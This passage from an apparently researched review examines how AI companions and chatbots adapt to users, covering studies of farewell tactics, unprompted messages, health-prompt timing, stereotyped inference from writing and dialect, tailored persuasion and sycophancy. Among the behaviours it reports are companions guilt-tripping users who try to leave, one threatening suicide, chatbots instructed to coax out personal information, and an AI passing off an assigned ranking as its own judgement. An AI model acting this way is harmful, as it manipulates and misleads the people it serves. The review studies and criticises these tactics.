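Many of the people who carried on were still trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% of them the person restated their wish to go. The person was being polite in 42.8%, curious in 30.5% and annoyed or uncomfortable in 14.8% (a conversation could fall into several categories). The researchers therefore counted messages such as "sorry, I really have to go" as engagement, as would an operator that judges its app by the number of messages people send.

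The researchers also asked participants how they had felt just after the chatbot's reply, and estimated how much of each tactic's effect those feelings explained. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger was associated with more messages and more words but not more time, which suggests quick retorts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison between replies, because the researchers randomised the replies but not the feelings, which participants reported only after chatting. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, better supports the curiosity explanation. The hint raised curiosity from just over 50 to about 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment was about 57 with or without it.

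That experiment was mainly designed to test whether the hint works better after a longer acquaintance. Participants chatted for either five or 15 minutes beforehand, and the length of the chat made no detectable difference. Like the audit, this suggests that the tactic doesn't depend on knowing the person. But 15 minutes is a very short acquaintance, and guilt in particular might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

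Neither experiment tested the hint at another moment, such as halfway through the conversation, so the results show which reply to a goodbye keeps people longest, but not how much of the effect comes from the timing.

### What the tactics cost the company

Some replies to a goodbye may drive users away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The neutral farewell scored 46 out of 100. The score rose to 74 when the app used verbal restraint, 70 when it implied that the chatbot would be hurt, and 60 when it pressured the user to answer. Telling users that they were leaving too soon scored 48 and the hint scored 43, neither clearly different from the neutral farewell.

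So the tactic that kept people longest in the earlier experiment had no measurable downside. In his interview with Karpas, De Freitas says this is because people are bad at noticing that this kind of hook is manipulating them. But his own data suggest that people noticed the manipulation and didn't mind it enough to want to quit, since readers rated all five tactics, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. That is closer to Klenk's account of open manipulation than to Susser's account of hidden influence. Readers of a printed exchange might react differently if an app kept doing this to them.

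The hint was less common than guilt, though one would expect it to be the most common tactic if companies had carefully tuned their apps to keep people talking. Perhaps nobody tuned these replies, and the models were imitating needy characters from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, optimisation or a side effect of training.

Nobody appears to have repeated the audit. Karpas was still relying on the 2025 figures in August 2026, so it isn't clear whether current versions of the apps use these tactics more or less. The newer evidence comes from Chen and Hiniker's interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with companions when they were aged 18 to 25. Thirteen of them also shared extracts from their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide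 when its user suggested ending the relationship. The interviews show that the pressure can be much harsher in an established relationship than anything in the experiments. They can't show how common any of this is, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences.

### Messages the system sends first

Once a person leaves, a chat system that can only reply can't message them until they write again. An operator can remove this limit by having the application start the model on a timer.

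*Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (SiliconANGLE, July 2025) described a Business Insider report that Meta was working on chatbots that would message Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram users unprompted, to bring them back and retain them. According to The Decoder, a bot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could send only one follow-up. TechCentral.ie reports that Meta confirmed the test and said its chatbots stop if the person doesn't answer the first follow-up.

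Whether such a limit holds depends partly on where the developer puts it. The developer can program the application to count messages and block a second one, or use the prompt to tell the model not to write again, which leaves the decision to the model. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, found both approaches in the code of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Companions and assistants use similar mechanisms to start up and write to the user, but assistants do so to continue a task, while companions more often treat the relationship as a reason to write. If a user asks a companion to stop, it may only add the request to its record of the relationship.

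Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they can describe what the systems could do but not how often they do it. They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. The women understood the mechanisms, and some had set the timers themselves, but they still felt that their companions were choosing to write to them.

A companion app can also withhold most of the messages it generates. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a companion that generated and assessed about 57,000 possible messages, or "thoughts", and sent 441 of them unprompted. Its most important filter blocked 62.6% of the candidates because they were on the same theme as the chatbot's last five turns. People answered 92 of the 441 messages (about a fifth) within an hour.

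That response rate is weak evidence that the messages brought anyone back, because some of those people would have opened the app in that hour anyway. To measure the messages' effect, the system would have had to withhold some at random, as health researchers do, and compare what people did next.

### Health prompts that people ask for

Someone who signs up for reminders to walk more wants the interruptions to work. The difficulty is choosing the right moment, and people aren't always good at choosing it themselves. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) describes a toothbrushing trial that sent prompts at times users had specified. In 47.6% of the 1,808 time windows where researchers recorded both a prompt and some brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived.

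A just-in-time adaptive intervention tries to send support when a person needs it or is likely to act on it. Researchers often test one with a micro-randomised trial, in which software repeatedly chooses at random whether to send each person a prompt, instead of assigning each person to a treatment once as in an ordinary trial. The researchers then compare what happened after moments with and without a prompt. Busy days, bad weather and differences between people tend to balance out because chance alone decides which moments get a prompt.

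*Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month trial with 287 people who had high blood pressure. Participants chose four times of day, and at each one the software had a 25% chance of sending a prompt about either exercise or salt. It tailored the exercise prompts to the weather, the day of the week and the person's mobility. Over 187,517 decision points, people took about 1% more steps in the hour after an exercise prompt than without one (confidence interval 2% fewer to 4% more, so possibly no effect). The salt prompts didn't lead people to report more low-salt food choices over the next day.

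But the salt prompts increased use of the app within an hour by 95.5%. This result was exploratory, and it isn't surprising, because the prompts had encouraged people to look up foods in the app. Still, a company that looked only at app use would have concluded that the prompts worked very well. Engagement can therefore be a misleading measure of success even when the operator wants what the user wants.

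Golbus and colleagues randomised whether to send a prompt, but not the times. To isolate the effect of timing, a trial needs to randomise both and then make two comparisons:

effect of a prompt at time t = average outcome with a prompt at t − average outcome without one at t

effect of timing = effect of a prompt in the morning − effect of a prompt in the afternoon

In *Personalizing digital mental health*, Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026) used software that picked one of three time windows at random for each of 373 adults every day for 60 days. The software also picked one of six kinds of mental-health tip or no tip. Three hours later, it asked participants to rate their mood from 1 to 9. On average, no kind of tip raised mood by more than 0.06 points, which is well within chance.

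The paper's abstract says that sending a message in the afternoon "was more effective", which is misleading. Mood ratings were 0.086 points higher overall for the late-afternoon window, but this was a difference in people's mood at different times of day, not in how much the tips helped. If people averaged 6.1 after the morning window and 6.2 after the afternoon one, with or without a tip, the afternoon ratings would be higher even though the tips had no effect at either time and their timing made no difference.

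Figueroa and colleagues found some signs that timing matters for particular messages. Two kinds of tip seemed to help in the morning among people in poor or fair health, and two other kinds worked less well in the late afternoon. But the study tested six kinds of tip in several circumstances, so a few such results could easily arise by chance, and the late-afternoon results were only just significant (p = 0.040 and 0.034).

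The same programme tested adaptation more directly in its full study of 1,121 people. One group got tips whose type and timing a learning algorithm had chosen, a second got tips at random, and a third got none. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by about a quarter overall, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that personalised timing caused the fall.

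To time a prompt to someone's state, the software also has to detect that state. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) gave 38 people who were trying to quit a chest strap and wrist sensors, which were supposed to trigger support when the wearer was stressed or smoking. Because of technical problems, the sensors didn't detect those moments as planned, so the researchers could analyse only the calmer, smoke-free ones. In the second week, participants who used the system as intended reported less negative mood after a prompt. The trial can't show whether support at the moments of greatest risk would have helped them more.

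Language models can also decide when to send a message. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), 90 people each described five moments from their past week, and eight versions of a language-model system judged whether each moment was suitable for a health message. The systems chose to send a message in 65% of decisions (2,345 of 3,600). Because the moments had already passed, the researchers could ask people what they thought of the messages but could not observe whether receiving one at the time would have changed what they did.

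## Language: what a model infers from how a person writes

Every message a person sends contains clues, such as its vocabulary, spelling and subject, from which a model can infer their age, education or nationality. The model's answer may change as a result, even though the person neither stated these traits nor asked for a tailored answer. This is called implicit personalisation.

The answer may become clearer, as when a nine-year-old gets a simple explanation of fever. It may become worse if the model guesses wrongly about the person or handles their dialect poorly. It may also become more persuasive if the inferred trait helps an operator sell something. Most studies measure only one of these outcomes, and some show only that the answer changed.

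Some researchers treat inferring a user's traits from their messages as a skill worth improving. *IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could read a person's past messages, identify which of 12 kinds of trait mattered for a new question, and answer accordingly. Users would welcome most of the ten tasks, such as recommending sports gear, though one involves building persuasive arguments around the user's traits. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than humans, but GPT-4o wrote both the past messages and the answers that counted as correct, so the test can't easily distinguish a good inference from a stereotype that several models share.

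### Separating stated identity from stereotyped topics

To detect stereotyping, researchers need to separate what people say about themselves from the topics they discuss. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) did this with 14,000 simulated conversations. In each one, a user introduced themselves and then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six further rounds. The researchers filled in fixed templates, so one user would say they often ate bread and another would use the same words about miso soup. They took most of the stereotyped items from social science research.

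| User's introduction | Topics | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No identity given | Neutral | Baseline |
| No identity given | Stereotyped | Whether topics alone produce a guess |
| States a group | Neutral | Whether the model retains the statement |
| States a group | Stereotyped for a different group | Which one prevails |

The conversations covered 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. The researchers used three fairly small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) with public weights, so they could examine the models' internal workings.

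### Reading the guess with a linear probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as its input. For each group k, it computes

score_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the list of activations, w_k is a list of weights for that group and b_k is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and picks the group with the highest score. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples whose correct group they already know.

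Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions, some of which stated an identity ("Hello I am a 16-year-old"). After each introduction, they added an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the model's activations. They then inserted the same sentence at several points in the test conversations and applied the probes, without leaving the sentence in the history.

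The probe's training examples did not mention miso soup, so the probe could not have learned from their wording to associate it with Asian users. If the probe picks "Asian" after six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the model's activations have come to resemble those it produces when a user says they are Asian.

That objection also applies to earlier probes. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes for Llama on conversations in which a language model played different kinds of user, including stereotyped ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier that used only the words and short strings of letters in those conversations, without a language model. It predicted the users' traits with 91% to 98% accuracy, about as well as the published probes. Llama may still have represented the users' traits internally, but the probes' accuracy can't show that it did.

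The newer method has weaknesses too. The unfinished sentence prompts the model to guess, so the probe may detect an inference the model would not otherwise have made. A probe also can't show whether the information it finds in the activations affects the reply.

### What the probes found

When users said nothing about their identity, stereotyped topics often changed the probes' readings greatly. By the end of conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% in neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Stereotypes about teenagers, women, men and Hispanic people, among others, also had significant effects on these two models. But some readings are hard to trust, because even in neutral conversations Llama and Gemma drifted towards treating the user as a child, and Gemma's probes for other traits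 became more random as the conversation went on.

Asking the models directly rarely revealed what they had inferred about a user. When asked "What is my race?", or the equivalent for another trait, they named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture".

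Stating an identity helped, but it didn't always correct the models' assumptions. When topics were neutral, the models mostly retained the stated identity. When topics pointed to a different group, Gemma's readings still shifted significantly for most groups. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe picked the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Llama's readings shifted less, but its probe still picked the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

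The answers themselves changed less. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often when users asked for things like book recommendations. It did so only for gender, where the increase was between 7.8% and 26.3% of answers.

Researchers can also use a probe to change the model's behaviour. Neplenbroek and colleagues multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a chosen factor and added the result to the model's activations. Despite the stereotyped topics, the stated group then became the model's likeliest completion of the unfinished sentence in over 77% of conversations. For users who had stated nothing, they pushed the model towards "no information" instead. That mostly failed, and the answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. So this remedy mainly helps people who are willing to tell a chatbot their race or gender.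 (Another approach, which a later section covers, is to show users the inferred profile and let them correct it.)

### From a guess to a different answer

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) connected activations to replies more directly. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user gave hints about who they were, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or a playground game. Both conversations in each pair ended with a request for five films. Across five models, hints associated with Black users and with children always changed the recommendations, while hints associated with white users never measurably did. Perhaps the default list was already close to what the models would recommend to a white user, but the experiment didn't test this.

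The researchers then subtracted the activations in the neutral conversation from those in the hinted one. Where the hints had a strong effect, a larger difference generally went with a larger change in the recommended films, with correlations as high as 0.87. In three of the models, they removed that difference while the model was writing, which often suppressed the change in recommendations. This is better evidence than a probe reading because it shows that the activations helped produce the answer. Telling the model to ignore demographics was often less effective than removing the difference, and occasionally increased the stereotyping.

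Nobody watched the films, so we can't say whether the lists got better or worse. A child who mentions the playground probably wants children's films, but someone who mentions Kwanzaa may just want a good thriller.

### Dialect

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models were less accurate, on average, when the same multiple-choice questions were written in a non-standard English dialect. Among questions the models had answered correctly in standard American English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English was 5 to 20 percentage points lower on two of the tests. Counting only those questions exaggerates the gap, because accuracy on them could fall but not rise, and it would probably have fallen by a few points even if they had been reworded in standard English. But accuracy also fell across the full set of questions.

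The most likely reason is poor comprehension rather than an inference about the user. The models did worst on Singaporean English, which also scored as the most unusual dialect under a language model trained on web text.

A model may also associate a writer's dialect with character traits. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted a technique from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. They gave language models tweets instead of recordings, and found that the models linked African American English with traits such as "lazy" and "dirty". Larger models and training on human feedback didn't solve the problem.

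Newer models still show this kind of bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini tended to rate the African American versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap widened when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, and widened further when the prompt named the dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often dialect changes a model's judgment. When six models classified the sentiment of social media posts, the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of posts, depending on the model. Those figures exclude posts whose label changed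 merely because of translation.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test the advice that three models, including GPT-5.2, give users, which is quite a different task from rating tweets. Users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. The prompts signalled the user's race through a first name, dialect, earlier chats or an outright statement.

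For each question, the researchers measured how far a signal of the user's race moved the answer from the one the model gave without it. The answers moved in almost the same way for Black and white users when the researchers used the same kind of signal for both (a correlation of about 0.98), but less similarly when they used two different kinds of signal for the same group (about 0.66). So how a prompt signalled race affected the answers more than which race it signalled. Names and earlier chats produced little or no average difference between Black and white users, whereas dialect and outright statements often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the signal.

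This makes it less likely that models simply infer a race and answer accordingly. A question in African American English may get a different answer because of its grammar, whatever the model infers about who wrote it. If the wording causes the difference, correcting the inferred race would not help. An audit that uses only names could also miss a model's different treatment of dialect speakers.

Voices also contain many cues, but models seem to use them less. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models made only limited use of age and gender cues in a voice, although most adapted easily when told that the speaker was a child.

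### Political orientation in ChatGPT

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would extrapolate from a few political opinions. They created a Republican and a Democratic persona, each with four opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but named no party. They gave these to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, either through custom instructions (a settings box where users describe themselves) or through its memory of earlier chats. A third, neutral persona gave no opinions. They then asked each version eight questions in new chats.

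Open questions about policy produced the clearest differences. When the Republican persona with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, the model suggested border barriers and merit-based immigration, although none of the persona's four opinions concerned immigration. It suggested automatic voter registration and clean energy to the Democratic one. But the model's choice of recent news stories showed no relationship to the persona, and its answers about the effects of climate change were broadly similar across personas.

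The researchers measured the size of the differences with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical vocabulary. These are the averages over the questions:

| Answers compared | Word overlap |
|---|---|
| Republican and Democratic, both through memory | 0.24 |
| Republican and Democratic, both through custom instructions | 0.24 |
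| Republican through memory and through custom instructions | 0.23 |
| Democratic through memory and through custom instructions | 0.30 |
| Democratic through custom instructions and neutral | 0.32 |

The two Republican versions were no more similar to each other than to their Democratic counterparts, so these averages can't separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation between replies. The researchers would have needed to ask each version the same question many times. The border policies are stronger evidence because they fit the persona and are absent from the neutral answer, but they come from a single reply to each question.

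The memory version was not entirely implicit either. ChatGPT kept arguing against the Republican persona's views on diversity programmes and vaccination, and after 30 prompts the researchers told it to remember those views. This kind of adaptation could give a real user more relevant answers or narrower ones. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu worry about echo chambers, but their study had no human participants, so it could not test whether people's opinions shift.

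Most research on implicit personalisation has that gap, as it examines what models write but not how this affects readers. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied how personalised models affect their users over time, but it instructed its models not to speculate about people's traits. It describes the effect of such inferences as an important gap.

### What a fixed style does

A system can also adapt by copying the way a person communicates. To tell whether this matching helps, one has to separate its effect from the effect of the style itself. If a friendly tone helps everybody, a chatbot that turns friendly with half its users will do better than one that never does, even if it picks that half at random. Matching adds a benefit only if different people do best with different styles.

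In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had 312 people find an embassy on a map with help from a chatbot that was either friendly or direct, regardless of who they were. Another 158 followed written instructions instead. About 76% succeeded with the friendly chatbot and 62% with the direct one, and the friendly chatbot's users were also about 6% more satisfied. Tone may not be the reason, because the friendly version also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and occasionally added tips about landmarks, while the direct version avoided unprompted clarifications.

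Derner and colleagues report that the friendly style improved success only among women, and they take this as support for personalising style. In their model, the friendly style almost tripled women's odds of success and raised men's by about a third. But a gap that large between women and men could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment supports being friendly and helpful to everyone at least as well as it supports personalising style.

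Style had less effect on a decision about money. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot used one of eight fixed styles with each person, combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational arguments. People then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. Donations didn't differ significantly between the eight styles (p = 0.07). Pessimistic chatbots collected more than optimistic ones, but the difference was tiny and its statistical significance was borderline (p = 0.05).

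Opinions and feelings changed more. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, thought them less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet if anything they gave more. An operator would therefore learn little from satisfaction ratings about whether a style was influencing decisions. The test of authority was weak, because in an earlier check only about a quarter of people recognised the optimistic, submissive chatbots as submissive.

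### Matching the style or tailoring the argument

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and then rank them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in advance without regard to the person's own.

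For half the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and a livelier tone with extraverts. Independently of this, for half of all participants it tied its arguments to their lives and values, using facts such as their job, income and age. The AI got these details from a questionnaire rather than inferring them from how people typed. All four combinations followed the same sequence of arguments and used a similar amount of the evidence, according to a check of the transcripts by another language model.

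The share of people who changed their ranking, with 60 in each group, was:

| | Plain style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|
| Untailored arguments | 27% | 43% |
| Tailored arguments | 55% | 63% |

Tailoring the arguments clearly affected how people ranked the companies. Of those who got tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who didn't. Their rankings also moved further towards the AI's, by the equivalent of about one extra swap of neighbouring companies for every four people. But when people rated how likely they were to invest in each company, tailoring made no detectable difference to how far those ratings moved in the AI's direction. Tailoring may mostly have changed the order of companies that people already rated about equally.

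The effect of matching the style is less certain. People whose chatbot matched its style to their personality changed their rankings more often (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and they moved no further towards the AI's ranking. Participants barely noticed the matching, rating how well the AI's style fitted them at 5.23 out of 7 with it and 4.72 without. The comparison chatbot wrote in a flat, plain style, so even a clear benefit might have come from livelier writing rather than from the match. Giving some participants a style matched to somebody else's personality would have isolated the effect of matching.

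Neither method detectably changed how people rated the AI's intelligence, likeability, trustworthiness or response quality, or made them more inclined to think its ranking was right. People did notice the tailored arguments, and those who got them felt more influenced (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), but they were still swayed.

Tailoring increased the AI's influence much more here than in the political experiments. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the type of decision may matter. Someone's income and age bear directly on how much investment risk they should take, but are much less useful for predicting which argument on immigration will convince them. Extra information explained much of the persuasion in politics, but it can't easily explain the extra influence here, because the AI used much the same evidence whether or not it tailored its arguments.

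This does not mean that people got better advice. The AI could find reasons in a person's life for whichever of the six rankings the researchers had assigned, and it presented that ranking as its own judgement. Participants learned only after their final choice that the ranking had been fixed in advance.

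## Disclosed needs: personal advice from a system that remembers

The investors in that experiment filled in one questionnaire for one decision. People who ask a chatbot about a marriage or a difficult mother disclose things gradually, and a system with memory can use them days later. Relationship advice often depends on the details, so people have good reason to tell a chatbot what they want and fear.

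### Three versions of one adviser

In Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a topic, such as personal boundaries, an old hurt or a difficult conversation the person needed to have. Everyone had first completed a long survey, which the researchers presented as an eligibility check, about their personality, values, health, recent life events and much else. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of three versions:

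- The control version started afresh each day.
- The memory version received a summary of the earlier sessions. After each session a language model rewrote the summary to add what the person had just said. Its instructions asked for detail, preferring "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" to "likes fondue".
- The survey version received a summary of the person's survey answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had put into plain English. A high score for "need for cognition", for example, became "likes mental challenges".

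The model received each summary in its system prompt, with instructions to use only relevant details and to be subtle about it, for instance by recommending the library as a quiet place to study without mentioning that the person likes quiet places. It was also told not to say that it had the summary. Participants learned which version they had used only after the trial, but they noticed the personalisation, rating the memory version 0.67 standard deviations more personalised than the control and the survey version 0.79.

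### What changed with use and what changed with personalisation

The table gives the main effects in standard deviations. For questions asked every day, the paper's standard deviation excludes stable differences between people, so those effects look larger than they would against the full spread of answers.

| Outcome | Each further day of use | Memory against control | Survey against control |
|---|---|---|---|
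| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice | +0.08 | −0.35 at the start | −0.41 at the start |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | – | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Conversation felt deep or intimate | +0.12 | −0.12 at the start | +0.01 at the start |
| Disclosures counted in transcripts | +0.13 | +0.25 | not significant |
| Comfort asking the chatbot for advice | – | −0.08 | −0.07 |
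| Regret about sharing or decisions | – | +0.08 | +0.13 |

All the daily changes were statistically significant. Of the differences between versions, only the two for acting on advice were.

Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points over the trial, and the averages for the three versions were all between 4.16 and 4.22. People using each version also found the chatbot more competent and useful over time. So they warmed to a chatbot that started afresh every day about as quickly as to one that remembered them. Some of the rise may be due to the topics, which moved from ideals on the first day to old hurts and difficult conversations later on. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

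Personalisation made people less willing to act on the advice at first. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know you too soon can feel intrusive. But the memory version had nothing stored on the first day, and its users were almost as reluctant as those with the survey version. A better explanation, from a footnote in the paper, is that both personalised versions had different instructions from the control version. They included guidance on how to personalise and a direction to match the person's tone, which isn't in the control prompt printed in the paper. The instructions alone may therefore have caused the reluctance, without any personal information. The survey group later closed roughly half of the gap with the control group, while the memory group showed no clear sign of catching up.

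To test whether people would rely on bad suggestions, the researchers asked them after the last session to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip, with a bonus for valid ones. An AI assistant offered 20 ideas, ten of which were meant to be impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. (One of the ten, replacing a compass needle, does work if you magnetise the wire.) People who had used the personalised versions accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the control group did. In an exploratory analysis, the memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas, by about half an idea (0.17 standard deviations). Because everyone saw the same suggestions, the task tests whether five days of personalised conversation made people less critical of an AI's ideas in general, but not whether they would follow bad advice about something personal, such as their marriage.

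People with the memory version did not feel that their conversations were more intimate. But when a language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in their messages, the number rose faster over the five days than in the control group (p = 0.011). The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and experiences. Averaged over the whole trial, the difference between the groups just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). If the effect is real, people may tell a system with memory more without noticing. This need not involve any pressure, because it is easier to continue a story when the listener already knows the beginning.

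The researchers also asked participants how comfortable they would be seeking advice from humans. By the end, participants in every group were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. This comparison is a little unfair because the final question was about the chatbot they had just used for five days, whereas the earlier one was about chatbots in general. The researchers report that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group, which ended up 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than the control group. They suggest that a chatbot drawing on a bank of facts seems like a machine, while one that continues yesterday's conversation seems more like a friend and so a better substitute for one. That doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot never continued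 an earlier day's conversation.

Neither personalised version clearly increased regret or how creepy the chatbot seemed. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

### Chatbots designed to draw out personal information

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that, unlike the memory version, were designed to collect personal information. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. One set produced an ordinary assistant. The other three told the model to gather personal information by simply asking for it, by helping first and then asking, or by responding sympathetically as it asked. Participants knew only that the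 study was about their experience of the chatbot, and the researchers explained its real purpose afterwards.

All three collecting strategies obtained much more personal information than the ordinary assistant. Over 90% of people disclosed something to them, compared with 24% of those who saw an optional form offering a more personalised chat in return for their details. The most common disclosures were fairly harmless, such as age, hobbies and country, but some people also mentioned their health or income.

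The sympathetic chatbots collected fewer items than the other two kinds of collecting chatbot, although the paper's abstract describes the social strategy as the most effective. Their advantage was that users trusted them about as much as the ordinary assistant and were no more likely to report giving false details. With the blunter chatbots, people more often complained about intrusive questions, and some invented names or kept their answers vague.

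The ordinary assistant rarely asked for personal details, so much of the gap between it and the others is due to people's tendency to answer when asked. Sympathy seems to have affected how people felt about the questions and how truthfully they answered. Adaptation probably helped too, since users of the sympathetic chatbots praised follow-up questions that related to what they had just said. One person who wanted advice about changing jobs was annoyed when a blunter chatbot asked for their name and age.

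### Framing an answer around someone's background

A chatbot that knows someone's job can explain things in terms they already understand, which researchers call contextualisation. For example, it might explain interest rates to a gardener by talking about plants. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether contextualisation and a warm manner each make an AI more persuasive.

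The researchers gave 407 people in the UK a fictional problem. A city is building flood barriers, and experts recommend setting money aside in case the project goes wrong, though this would leave less for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again. The arguments were the same for everyone, but some people got explanations built around their work, studies or hobbies, and some got praise, friendly greetings and emojis. The researchers varied these two features independently, making four versions, so some people got both and some got neither.

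The plain version was the most persuasive. With contextualisation alone, participants lost about 7 points less confidence in the experts, and warmth alone had a similar effect. With both contextualisation and warmth, the chatbot was nearly as persuasive as the plain version (3.6 points less, which could be chance). Personal references may seem natural from a chatty assistant and odd from a formal one, but Yazan and colleagues didn't ask participants about this.

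Neither feature detectably changed people's decisions or their trust in the chatbot. In all four versions, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approval. The experiment could not measure reliance on wrong answers because the scenario had no correct answer.

Tailoring worked better in Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, perhaps because the personal details there were relevant to the choice. A gardening analogy adds no new reason to doubt a flood budget, and it made the answers about 21 words longer.

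### Agreeing with the user

A system that has a lot of personal information about a user may also agree with them too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Training that rewards models for pleasing users may be part of the cause, but personal information can make the problem worse.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use the researchers' chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, for their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave each student's history to five models, along with ten requests for advice adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest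 that the person had done anything wrong.

The models received either the full history or a short memory profile drawn from it. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without history | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
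| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

Penn State's summary, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, overstates the evidence. Jain and colleagues compared replies with and without a history, but did not measure whether agreement grew between the first day and the fourteenth. The students used only one of the five models, and the problems in the test were not their own. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the student (15 points for Llama 4 Scout), so part of the effect may come from the length of the input.

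In three of the models, a short profile had a larger effect than the full conversations. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which could account for much of the difference, but the summarising may matter too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems made models more sycophantic than the plain chat history did, and that extracting the memories contributed substantially. A summary might record a user's belief but omit the reply that corrected it.

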